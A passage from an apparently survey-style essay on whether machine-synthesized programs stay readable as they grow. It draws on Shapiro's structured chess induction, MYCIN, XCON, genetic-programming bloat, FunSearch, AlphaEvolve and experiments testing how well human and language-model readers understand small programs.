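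Lipton doubted that long rule lists are transparent. Rudin's argument doesn't depend on their being transparent, because it is about small models. If no model that fits on a page can solve a problem, her argument gives no reason to prefer a million-line program to a network.

### Language models that write readable models

Language models may extend the range of problems that small programs can handle. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system that prompts a language model for one rule at a time. The language model receives up to 100 training examples and writes a short Python function that picks out a group of positive cases. CLIPPER tests the function on all the training data and gives it a weight. It then gives more importance to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, draws a new sample and prompts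 for another rule. The finished program classifies a new case by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, without using the language model.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a conventional method from 1999 that weights its rules in the same way but finds them by a statistical search. When both methods were limited to samples of 100 examples, CLIPPER had the lower error at every training set size. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's error rate was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%, averaged over seven datasets. When SLIPPER could search all the data, it caught up at about 500 training examples. But when CLIPPER's language model also received a summary of the best single condition for each input, CLIPPER did better at eight of nine sizes. The typical program had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the set-up.

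Part of the advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge of the world. When the researchers replaced the names of inputs and categories with meaningless labels, the error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. So meaningful names helped the model write the rules, as well as helping people read them.

The gains were larger for text. In five spam-detection and review-sentiment tasks, both methods could test only whether certain words appeared. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER was wrong 16.4% of the time and SLIPPER 26.0%. This is progress on a kind of data that readable models have usually handled badly. But these comparisons are with other readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a user gives up by not using a network.

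*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does include black boxes. The researchers had coding agents invent new kinds of models for predicting numbers from tables. They ranked each model's accuracy on 65 datasets, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. To measure readability, they gave a language model a printed description of a fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input.

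Existing models showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabPFN, a black box, had the best accuracy rank, 0.16, but the language model correctly answered only 17% of the questions about it. For the most readable existing models, the language model answered up to 69% correctly, but their accuracy ranks were between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, one of the new models, nearly matched TabPFN with a rank of 0.19, and the language model answered 71% of the questions about it correctly, slightly more than for the best older model.

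Ranks can make small differences look large, because a model only slightly worse than hundreds of others still ranks below all of them. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on the 65 datasets, but they tested readability on models refitted to simpler artificial data. A version of HingeEBM that predicts well on a complicated real dataset may have a longer description that is harder to follow. The reader was also a language model, so the readability scores don't show that people would understand the descriptions equally well.

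## What happens to machine-made programs as they grow?

The three rules for predicting new charges take less than a minute to read, and CLIPPER's programs rarely take more than a few minutes. Many tasks need longer programs, and the extra length makes some of the five tests of understanding much harder but barely affects others.

Each extra level in a decision tree can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 20 has up to $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ of them. A single decision is still easy to trace, as in the 10,000-node tree discussed earlier, because it takes at most 20 tests. But reading every node of a full tree at the same ten seconds each would take nearly three years of full-time work, and adding another level would roughly double that time.

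Most programs aren't written out as trees. A program with 20 if-statements in a row fits on a page but has up to 1,048,576 paths, since each statement can go either way. If the statements don't affect each other, the number of paths doesn't matter, because a reader can learn each statement separately.

A program becomes harder to understand when its parts share variables. Suppose line 12 of a pricing program sets `discount` to 0.1 for large orders, and line 900 charges for delivery only if `discount` is 0. If someone edits line 12 to give every customer a small discount, delivery also becomes free for everyone, and no code near line 12 shows that this will happen. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact like this, and one with 200 parts has 19,900.

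Programmers keep large programs understandable by dividing them into functions that exchange only a few values, and by writing each calculation once and calling it wherever they need it. Nothing steers an automatic search toward either practice unless the scoring method or the programming language favors it. If the score depends only on outputs, two copies of a calculation score the same as one shared function. If the search later changes one copy, a reader has to compare the two and work out whether the difference matters.

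### Correct trees that chess experts could not follow

Researchers met this problem around 1980, with trees far smaller than a million leaves. Ross Quinlan's ID3 was one of the first programs to build decision trees from examples. Donald Michie, who led a machine intelligence group in Edinburgh, recalled that ID3 once produced a completely correct and efficient tree for a chess ending, but the tree made no sense to chess experts.

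In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) looked for a way to get a readable program without losing ID3's accuracy. In his harder test, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook, with White to move. The program has to decide whether White can force a win in each of the 209,718 legal positions. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this ending, and the chess masters he asked thought nobody could write down complete rules for it.

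He developed his method, structured induction, with Tim Niblett. A chess expert first splits the problem into smaller questions, and splits those again until a programmer can write a test for each. In this ending, White wins unless something delays the pawn, so the expert listed the possible delays, such as a check or a threatened checkmate. He then supplied example positions for one small question at a time. ID3 built a tree from them, which became a single named test in the question above it.

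The finished program has nine small trees on four levels. One of them decides whether Black can exploit a check to stop the pawn. In plain words, it reads:

```
if the black king is in its own rook's way:             no
else if Black can skewer the king or attack the pawn:   yes
else if the black king can help from the a-file:        yes
else if the black king can help from the eighth rank:   yes
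else if the white king has too many squares to guard:   yes
else:                                                   no
```

A skewer is an attack that forces one piece to move and expose another behind it. Each test either settles the answer or leads to the next test, so a reader never has to keep track of several branches. Shapiro concluded that people can handle trees of this shape with no more than about seven tests.

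After four weeks' work and 101 examples, the program was wrong about 1,918 positions, or just under 1%. Danny Kopec, a strong American player, helped refine it for another six weeks, which cut the errors to 15. By then Shapiro had a complete table of right answers to check against, and he corrected the last 15 in under two hours. Having the program print every question and its answer as it ran was enough to find the faults, and the small trees made them easy to correct.

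Shapiro then gave ID3 all the same tests without dividing the problem into smaller questions. It built 50 different trees, all completely correct, with an average of 96 nodes. These were the trees he considered unreadable, although they were about a hundredth the size of the 10,000-node tree. They took about 15% less computation to run than the structured program, and he thought this was a small sacrifice for readability.

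However, he rated readability himself, calling the trees built without structure "poor" and the ones built from an expert's examples "excellent", and did not test other readers. Chess players may also have found the structured program familiar because a chess player had designed it.

### Who supplied the structure?

The structured program needed 61 examples in its final form. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the smaller questions, its trees were right about 72% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "won". Building a correct tree without the structure took about 175 examples. Using a measure from information theory, he estimated that the expert's division of the problem accounted for 84% of the program's ability to classify positions.

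The structure that made the program readable came mostly from a person, and the automatic search filled in the small pieces. Robert Reinke, a student, applied the method to two related problems. In a report appended to Shapiro's thesis, he wrote that he and his colleague could often tell what a tree should look like before they ran ID3. He warned that larger problems might take too many hours to divide up by hand. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Hayes-Michie later worked on automating the development of concepts from examples.

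Structuring a program can also hide its complexity instead of removing it. Shapiro's easier test was the ending with a king and pawn against a lone king, which has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. His program for it has six small trees with 83 nodes in total and gives the right answer for every position. Yet he found these trees less understandable than the ones for the harder ending.

He blamed the table of right answers, which in this case he had from the start. When a tree got a position wrong, he often altered the code inside one of its tests until the error disappeared. The tests became "cumbersome and internally opaque", while the trees that used them still looked tidy. Program synthesis usually works in a similar way, because the search can check every candidate against the right answers or a score. Readers should therefore look inside a well-named function in such a program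 before trusting its name.

Some of the length came from requiring the trees to be right in every position. One of the trees for the easier ending has 17 nodes, including two tests for special cases such as the edge of the board. Without these tests it has 13 nodes and is still right in about 99.998% of positions, with only one or two wrong. Shapiro suggested that for harder problems it may be better to leave out rare exceptions and deal with them separately, but a search that counts only correct answers would keep every exception.

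### The human window

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, described a "human window", the range within which people can follow a program. A program for the rook ending in chess can fall outside this range in two ways. It can store the answer to each of the 209,718 positions, which avoids calculation but produces a table nobody could memorise. Or it can store only the rules of chess and try every sequence of moves, which leaves little to remember but far too much to work out. Shapiro put the size of a naive search at more than $8^{38}$ positions, or about $2 \times 10^{34}$. A person needs something in between, with a manageable amount both to remember and to work out.

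Lipton distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, one based on a model's size and the other on the computation needed to run it. A tree with a million leaves is too large for a person to simulate. A ten-line program that searches billions of positions takes too many steps, even though every line is clear. Keeping programs short therefore solves only the size problem.

### Large rule bases written by people

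Programs with hundreds or thousands of readable rules existed long before language models, and people wrote most of them by hand. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind comparison, specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of doctors. MYCIN could also show users which rules had led to a conclusion.

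William Clancey tried to teach medical students with these rules and described the difficulties in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule prohibited giving tetracycline to children under eight because the drug stains developing teeth, but the program didn't include that reason. Only a student who knows the reason can see that a life-threatening infection might justify breaking the rule.

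Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The age check kept the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it looked exactly like a medical criterion. Clancey also reported that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them. MYCIN's rules were easy to trace and had meaningful names, but readers still lacked the information needed to edit them correctly.

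XCON had a different problem, in that it kept working well but became harder to change. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used it from about 1980 to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. In a 1987 paper on its maintainability, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Shapiro wrote in 1983 that one finished rule per person per day was considered adequate progress. At that rate, changing 3,100 rules a year would take about 12 people working full time.

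Digital's remedy was much like Shapiro's. Its engineers developed a language called RIME, for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). In RIME, programmers had to state each rule's role in the larger task, which readers of the old rules had been left to guess.

Cyc is much larger. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense, and his team wrote millions of statements in formal logic, most of them easy to read one at a time. A collection that large is hard to keep free of contradictions, so the team divided it into contexts that may contradict each other. A statement's consequences therefore depend on which contexts apply. Cyc also came to rely on many special-purpose reasoning modules, because general logical deduction was too slow. It can list the steps behind a conclusion, but predicting what it will conclude from a new statement is probably much harder.

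Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had argued in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), that many large systems were already beyond anyone's understanding. Programmers had patched them for years and then left, and the programs had no underlying theory that would let a newcomer work out what a part was for. He made an exception for programs based on a strong theory, such as those that do algebra. He worried that institutions would go on acting on the output of the others when nobody knew the criteria behind it. Weizenbaum argued from experience and did not measure anyone's understanding, but his explanation is close to Naur's.

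Synthesized programs differ from these systems in ways that could make them harder or easier to understand. Clancey could use medical knowledge to recover the doctors' reasons for MYCIN's rules, but a rule found by a search comes with no such reasons.

XCON became difficult partly because people kept adapting the same program to new products. The owner of a synthesized program could instead change the specification and search again for a shorter program. But the new program may differ from the old one throughout, in which case anyone who had understood the old one has to start again.

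### Code that does nothing

The oldest large body of evidence on programs found by search comes from genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the early 1990s. This method starts with random programs, keeps those that score well, and makes new ones by changing them or swapping pieces between them. Researchers soon noticed that the programs kept getting longer after their scores had stopped improving, and called this bloat.

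Some of the extra code has no effect. For ordinary numbers, `x + 1` and `x + 1 + 0 * (y - 3 * x)` always give the same result. But the longer version may have an advantage during the search. A random change inside its brackets doesn't alter the result, so its offspring are more likely to score as well as it does.

Langdon and Poli proposed a more general explanation in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997). For any given score, there are many more long programs than short ones, because there are countless ways to pad a short program. A search that selects only for score therefore tends to drift towards long programs, even if length brings no advantage.

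Researchers usually limit this growth by subtracting a penalty for length from the program's score or by capping its depth. Koza's usual cap of 17 levels keeps a computer from running out of memory, but it still allows programs far too large for a person to follow. At that depth, a program built from two-input operations can have about 131,000 end points.

Software can remove code that provably does nothing, so the `0 *` example is easy to fix. Code that could matter in principle but never does in context is harder to remove. In a mild case from Shapiro's rook program, one of the small trees tests whether White can capture the rook immediately, but the top-level tree has already dealt with every position where the answer is yes. Someone reading the small tree alone would think the test affects the result. Shapiro knew it didn't because he had counted how many of the 209,718 positions each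 test decided, and this one decided none.

### Short programs that taught mathematicians something

The best example of people learning from a synthesized program comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid of 6,561 without any three lying on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. Each point has eight coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The previous best solution had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

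A language model wrote only a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program written by people then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. When several functions were equally good, the search favoured building on the shorter ones.

Reading the code helped with a related problem. The researchers noticed that a function treated the coordinates in groups of three and that its solution stayed the same if they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry, which let them tackle larger cases and improve a long-studied bound. This goes well beyond tracing, since they applied an idea from the program to problems it had not solved. But the function was very short, and people had designed everything around it.

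AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that came next, can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines. In a 2025 paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that it had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such matrices. AlphaEvolve did this by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods, and the method that program found is a large table of coefficients. A reader of the code can learn how the computer looked for the method, but not why 48 multiplications are enough.

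Another program that people valued for its clarity was also tiny. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic on the processor time and memory that a job needs and a machine has free. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The researchers sometimes asked for a program that searches for one good solution, and sometimes for a program that gives a solution for every problem size. Readers can expect to learn more from the second kind, because a program that works for every size has to contain some general pattern.

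Language models may also produce better-organised code than genetic programming did. They learned from code that people wrote for others to read, so they tend to use functions, comments and sensible names. However, the search still keeps whichever version scores best, and a false comment doesn't lower the score. If a later change makes a comment false, the reader is worse off than with no comment.

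### Are published programs readable because they are small?

Some researchers now explicitly limit the size of their programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* acknowledges that large programs are hard for people to understand and sets a maximum depth of 4. If this means that every path has at most four conditions, a program can have up to 15 conditions. Each condition has five coefficients and a constant, so the program can contain 90 numbers. The program printed in the paper has only two conditions and chooses among three standard scheduling rules.

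Limiting a program's depth can make it perform worse. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the best program of depth $d$ falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times $c^d$, where $c$ is a number below 1 that describes how much each condition narrows down the situation. If $c$ is 0.8, going from depth 4 to depth 8 would cut this maximum shortfall by about 60%. The actual shortfall could be much smaller, because the proof gives only an upper bound.

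The small programs beat every neural method in the comparison on problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, where their schedules took 1.0% longer than the best known ones. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, their schedules took 9.1% longer than the best known, compared with 6.5% for the best neural scheduler and 17.0% for a neural network that chose between the same standard rules.

But the researchers trained a separate program for each scheduling problem. A factory could do the same, since a short training run takes less than a minute. A single program that worked for all factories would probably have to be longer.

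Other readable programs were small for similar reasons. Verma and colleagues tried short program shapes before long ones, and CORELS penalizes every rule. In 2026, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* presented chess rules learned from 1,297 moves by beginners. It describes a strategy as a short list of logical conditions. In its example, a move is a fork if the piece that moved attacks two different squares holding opposing pieces. The learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a far easier standard to meet than Shapiro's 209,718 correct answers.

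That paper also proposes measuring interpretability by the size of the model, because earlier research found that the two are correlated. Size is convenient for comparing small programs, but it can't show whether a large, well-structured program could be readable. By that measure, Shapiro's nine small trees could score no better than one tangled tree with the same number of nodes.

The published examples give good evidence that machines can write short programs that people can read, but very little evidence about long ones. Shapiro's work suggests that structure could keep longer programs readable, but his program was still small by today's standards, and an expert had supplied the structure. A more informative experiment would gradually raise the depth limit on one task and check what readers could still predict at each depth. *Learning Explainable Representations* leaves the study of readers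 to future work, and *Scheduling That Speaks* had ChatGPT explain its two-condition program.

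## What do readers understand when they are tested?

Few researchers who call their programs readable have tested them on readers. Most experiments use programs of about ten lines or fewer, and the participants are usually students or online workers. These experiments show what makes even short programs hard to understand, but they can't show how well people would understand a program of a thousand lines.

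### The same model in four formats

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested inexperienced users on four ways of writing down a classification model: a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each; a decision tree; a set of if-then rules; and a set of oblique rules, which test weighted sums. The participants used the models to answer questions, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence.

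Decision tables did best on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use. A small tree can be turned into a table without changing its answers, so this is evidence that equivalent models can differ in how well people read them. Larger models generally led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, though the effect was weaker in parts of the experiment.

Asking people what they think of a model can give a different result from testing them on it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports about 3,000 judgments by online workers of how plausible they found various rules. The workers had no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones. The paper relates this to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be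 more likely than A alone. An extra condition can make a rule more convincing even though it then covers fewer cases. A reader who finds a program persuasive may therefore understand it no better than one who doesn't, so experiments need questions with right and wrong answers.

### What makes ten lines hard?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied which kinds of complexity cause the most difficulty. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them rules about which foods imaginary aliens like or which drugs suit them. The participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

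Each participant did three kinds of task. In one, they worked out what the rules recommend for a particular alien. In another, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the third, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct.

The researchers varied the rules in three ways:

- The rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended 2 or 5 things.
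- The rules used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which are combinations of facts that can recur. For instance, a rule set might define "cheerful" as "laughing and it is the weekend" and then use "cheerful" in later rules. In some versions, the concept had a name like this. In others, the full combination appeared each time.
- The facts about the alien appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

New concepts added the most difficulty to the tasks, followed by extra length and then repetition. This order was the same for all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

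The result casts doubt on the usual advice to keep large programs readable by dividing them into named parts. Readers have to learn each new part, and in a ten-line program they have little chance to benefit from doing so. In a long program that uses the same function fifty times, learning it may well be worth the effort, but Lage and colleagues didn't test programs that long. Shapiro's chess programs also had an advantage over the alien rules, because chess players already knew most of the concepts.

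### Can a machine-learned program teach people something?

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, which requires that people who study what a system has learned do better than people who study only the training data. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran two experiments with programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules. They claim the experiments are the first to show that a system can meet Michie's standard.

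The first experiment examined what makes such programs readable. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each studied four short programs that define family relationships in terms of "father" and "mother", and answered seven questions about each program. Each relationship was called `p`, so the students had to work out what it was. Some versions included a helper rule, `p1`, which means "parent" and can shorten the program.

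| Relationship | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 of 78 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 of 78 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 of 78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 of 78 | 4.2 |

The averages are calculated from the scores that Muggleton and colleagues report for students who named each relationship correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Length is a poor guide to difficulty here. The great-grandparent program is the longest without the helper, but students scored highest on it. They scored lowest on "ancestor", which is recursive, or defined in terms of itself. A person's ancestors are their parents and the parents of their ancestors. Every student saw the programs in the order of the table, so practice may have raised the scores for "great-grandparent". But it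 should have helped with "ancestor" too, unless the students were getting tired.

The low number for "grandfather" may have another cause. As printed in the paper, the three-line version with the helper defines a grandparent on the father's side, who could be a grandmother. Its writers apparently missed this mistake. If the students saw this version, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it.

Some students saw programs in which codes such as `q1` replaced "father" and "mother", and two-letter strings replaced people's names. Meaningful names made the programs easier to understand. Students who correctly named the relationship a program defined also scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it incorrectly. But asking students to name the relationship before they answered the questions didn't help, so the better students may have been better at both naming and answering.

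The helper rule reduced the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but it seemed to raise scores only for students who saw codes instead of names and didn't have to name the relationship first. Even for these students, the evidence is weak ($p = 0.09$). This result, like those of Lage and colleagues, suggests that shortening a small program by adding a new concept doesn't reliably make it clearer.

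Skill mattered as well. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who had a strong background in Prolog, 13 answered every question correctly.

### From 1.8 to 5.2 out of 7

The second experiment tested Michie's standard directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as an invented chemistry problem about whether two substances react and give off heat. A program called Metagol learned four rules from a few examples. The researchers then divided 43 students into two groups.

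The 22 students in the first group had to find the rules themselves from the same examples. Thirteen tried to write them down, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. They then saw Metagol's rules, took a similar test and averaged 5.24. The second group of 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33, not significantly different from the first group's 5.24.

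This is good evidence that people can use a machine-learned program that they could not have found themselves, though the size of the gain needs some caution. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing at those five would earn an average of 2.5 points. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students gave up on some of the questions. The average for students who saw the rules immediately was about 1.8 points higher than the average from guessing.

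The test was also fairly narrow. The students applied four rules to new cases and were shown the rules again when the questions began. This tests whether they could trace the program and predict new outputs, but not whether they could edit it or foresee an unwanted consequence. The study compared the rules with raw examples, so it doesn't show whether the students would have learned less from a neural network.

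### Readable programs that did not help

Some of the same researchers later found that a correct program can make people perform worse. In a 2021 paper, *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues had people learn simple two-player games, with or without a machine-learned program as an explanation of how to play. Some of the programs helped, but others left people playing significantly worse than those who had learned without an explanation.

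Ai and colleagues explain the difference with two limits, which are closely related to Michie's "human window". A program is unlikely to help if a person has to search through too many possibilities to absorb it, or if following it takes more mental work than solving the problem directly. People who judge a program by its text can easily forget the second limit. A beginner at noughts and crosses may find a winning move faster by looking at the board than by checking three nested conditions about pairs of lines.

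In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested 62 people on a task closer to auditing, which was to check plans for a robot in a game of capture-the-flag. Each plan was a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Participants had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the constraints would stay safe and complete its task. Some saw formulas, while others saw a near-English version or a decision tree.

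On average, participants were right only 45% of the time. They tended to approve plans, so they did better on the valid ones and missed many of the faults. Those who already knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. Participants overall felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. Every symbol in these constraints had an exact definition, which is the main advantage people claim for code, but that was not enough to let readers foresee what the robot could do.

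Two other experiments compared readable models with hidden ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a simple linear model, and showed its workings to only some of them. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much to look at. In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested how well people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input in two public-policy problems. People understood black-box models as well as interpretable ones, and more information about a model sometimes confused them.

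These results suggest that people use a readable model well only if they have a clear task and the material is limited to what the task requires. The results don't show that hiding a model is a good idea, because people who can't see a model have no way to find errors like the one involving asthma in the pneumonia model.

### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers measure the programs instead. Kohler and colleagues did this for about 40,000 small policies. They took existing networks for standard control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, and trained simpler policies to imitate them. These policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees and very small ReLU networks. They then measured each policy's computing time per action and its size in bytes, the two measures described earlier.

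Both measures depend heavily on how the policy is written. A policy for driving a car up a hill can appear as a single line, `action = policy.predict(s)`, which would seem very readable judged by length alone. Written out in full, the same policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, using nine numbers in all, and picks the action with the largest sum. The common format requires every policy's arithmetic to be written out in this way.

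Trees were more readable than networks on the time measure, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters on the size measure. The size result agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree, although the networks tested here were at most 16 units wide.

Making a policy more readable did not always reduce its reward. In a spacecraft-landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. Only policies that were simple enough solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can stop a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for the spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

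The simple policies almost always matched the original networks on the standard control problems, but on average they did worse than the networks on the harder tasks, which were robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how much time a good policy needed. If this holds more widely, short, readable solutions exist mostly for problems that someone has already reduced to a few useful measurements.

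Kohler and colleagues tested no readers. They support their two measures by showing that the measures agree with earlier experiments on people, which found, for example, that trees are easier to read than equations. But the measures ignore meaningful names and most program structure, both of which helped people in other experiments. A policy gets the same time whether its input is called `speed` or `s[1]`. The common format also removes most of the structure that a programmer would use. If a program calls one function ten times, the written-out version contains ten copies of it. Shapiro's nine small chess trees would lose much of their advantage in this format.

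### One language model explains, another rebuilds

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as a substitute for readers. One copy of the model received a program and described it in ordinary language. A second copy received only this description and an account of the programming language, and tried to write the program again. If the new program behaves like the old one, the description must have preserved what matters. For a set of $n$ programs, the score is

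$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rebuilt version of program $\pi$, and $B$ measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1. The second copy had five attempts at each program, and only the best one counted.

The method has a loophole. The first copy could dictate the program line by line, or read out all the weights of a network, and the second could write everything down. Bashir and colleagues therefore told the first copy to give a high-level description without programming jargon, and a third copy rejected descriptions that contained jargon.

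One experiment tested GPT-4 on C programs for ten simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding prime numbers. GPT-4 correctly rebuilt all ten ordinary programs, but none of the winning entries from a contest for the most unreadable C code. Both sets of programs solved the same problems, so the way the code was written made the difference.

The main test used 20 synthesized programs for playing MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources and train units to fight. The printed example has ten lines. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94% of situations and got the same result in 84% of matches, compared with 73% and about 62% for a different program picked at random from the same set.

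Bashir and colleagues then added lines that do nothing. The rebuilt programs chose the same action 87% of the time with 10 such lines and 73% with 23, at which point the description was no more helpful than a random program from the set. For ten programs that people had written in Java, the figure fell from 98% to 85% with 71 useless lines. This is especially worrying for synthesized programs, because automatic search tends to produce code that does nothing. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may be harder to mislead.

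A description can get a high score even when it contains an error. In one case, the original program orders units to attack any enemy within range, but the description said that these units stay idle and guard the base. The second copy restored the right command anyway. The second copy also moved the order to train workers out of an inner loop, which lowered the order's priority. This changed nothing in the test games, because early in the game the player can't yet afford or train anything that would compete with the workers. A person who relied on the description would have been wrong about one command and uncertain about the priorities, even though the score would have been high.

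Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. They consider tests on people the best evidence. They also warn against training a system to maximise their own score, because it might learn to produce descriptions that only another machine can use.

### Are language models better at reading code than weights?

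Language models are now the most likely first readers of any long synthesized program, and there is good evidence that they can follow short code. CRUXEval (Gu et al., 2024) tests models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output 81% of the time when it worked through the steps, and language models have become much more capable since then.

Judging a program as a whole seems to be harder. EquiBench, a 2025 test by Wei and colleagues, measured whether language models could tell if two programs always give the same output. In the two hardest categories, the best models were right less than 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The models often seemed to rely on how similar the code looked. Both tests are older than the strongest models of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

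Language models can also read some networks, such as the Breakout network that two of them translated into Python. But another language model had written that network's weights directly, and weights from ordinary training are much less orderly. Claude has written programs for trained attention heads, but Hayes and colleagues gave it examples of what each head did rather than the head's weights, so this doesn't show that a language model can read trained weights.

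The closest comparison is the readability test in *Agentic-imodels*. A language model answered far more questions correctly about HingeEBM, a readable model, than about TabPFN, a neural network. But HingeEBM was small and the two models were not equivalent, so the test can't separate the effect of using code from the effect of size.

A machine reader also has less need of readable code for some tasks. It can run a program or a network on thousands of inputs, so individual outputs are easy to check in either form. Code probably helps more with questions about all possible inputs or about which part to change. Even then, a program of a million lines may be too long for a language model to process at once, so the model would have to select which parts to read.

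### Does a correct explanation give a person understanding?

Suppose a language model examines a 50,000-line program and correctly tells a judge that the program recommended against bail because the defendant had missed two court dates. The judge now knows the reason for one output, but not whether one missed date would have been enough or whether the program treats younger defendants differently. She can ask the language model, and it may answer correctly each time. But then the language model is analyzing the program for her, much as a verification tool can prove a property of a program without anyone following the proof.

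Following Michie's standard, researchers could test whether the judge has learned anything herself by asking her to predict the program's output for new defendants, without further help, before and after she reads the explanation. In Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, people did better on such a test after reading four rules. Ai and colleagues found that other correct explanations did not help. A short explanation of a very long program also has to leave out almost everything, and a reader who doesn't know what is missing may become more confident without becoming more accurate. This happened to Siu and colleagues' participants even though they had the complete constraints in front of them.

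Machine explanations can still be useful. The judge may only need to know whether the record of missed court dates is correct, and she can see from the explanation what to check. But an engineer who wants to rely on the program for years must be able to predict what it will do, and correct answers to past questions don't guarantee that.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared how well readers understand a large synthesized program and an equivalent neural network. The experiments on people used rules, formulas or small models, and when they included a black box, its workings were usually hidden. Participants did not get the weights, or the features and circuits that interpretability researchers can extract from them. Kohler and colleagues compared programs with networks, but they took their measurements on computers without testing readers, and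 their policies were small and only imitated the same original policy. Bashir and colleagues compared programs only with other programs.

Researchers already have some of the material for a direct test. The Breakout network comes with a Python version that makes the same decisions on every board, and Tracr can turn any suitable RASP program into an equivalent network. Researchers could set the same questions and time limit for both forms, asking readers, for example, what the policy will do in an unusual situation or what to change to correct a fault. The test would favour the networks, however, because these networks have much tidier weights than training produces.

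A fair test would also have to give both groups proper tools. Programmers rarely read a long program from start to finish, because they can search it, pause it at any point and inspect its variables. Readers of the network would need comparable tools, such as labelled features they can change to see the effect. Otherwise the result would mostly reflect the decades programmers have had to develop tools for code, since tools for reading networks are only a few years old.

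## Are questions about programs provably easier to answer?

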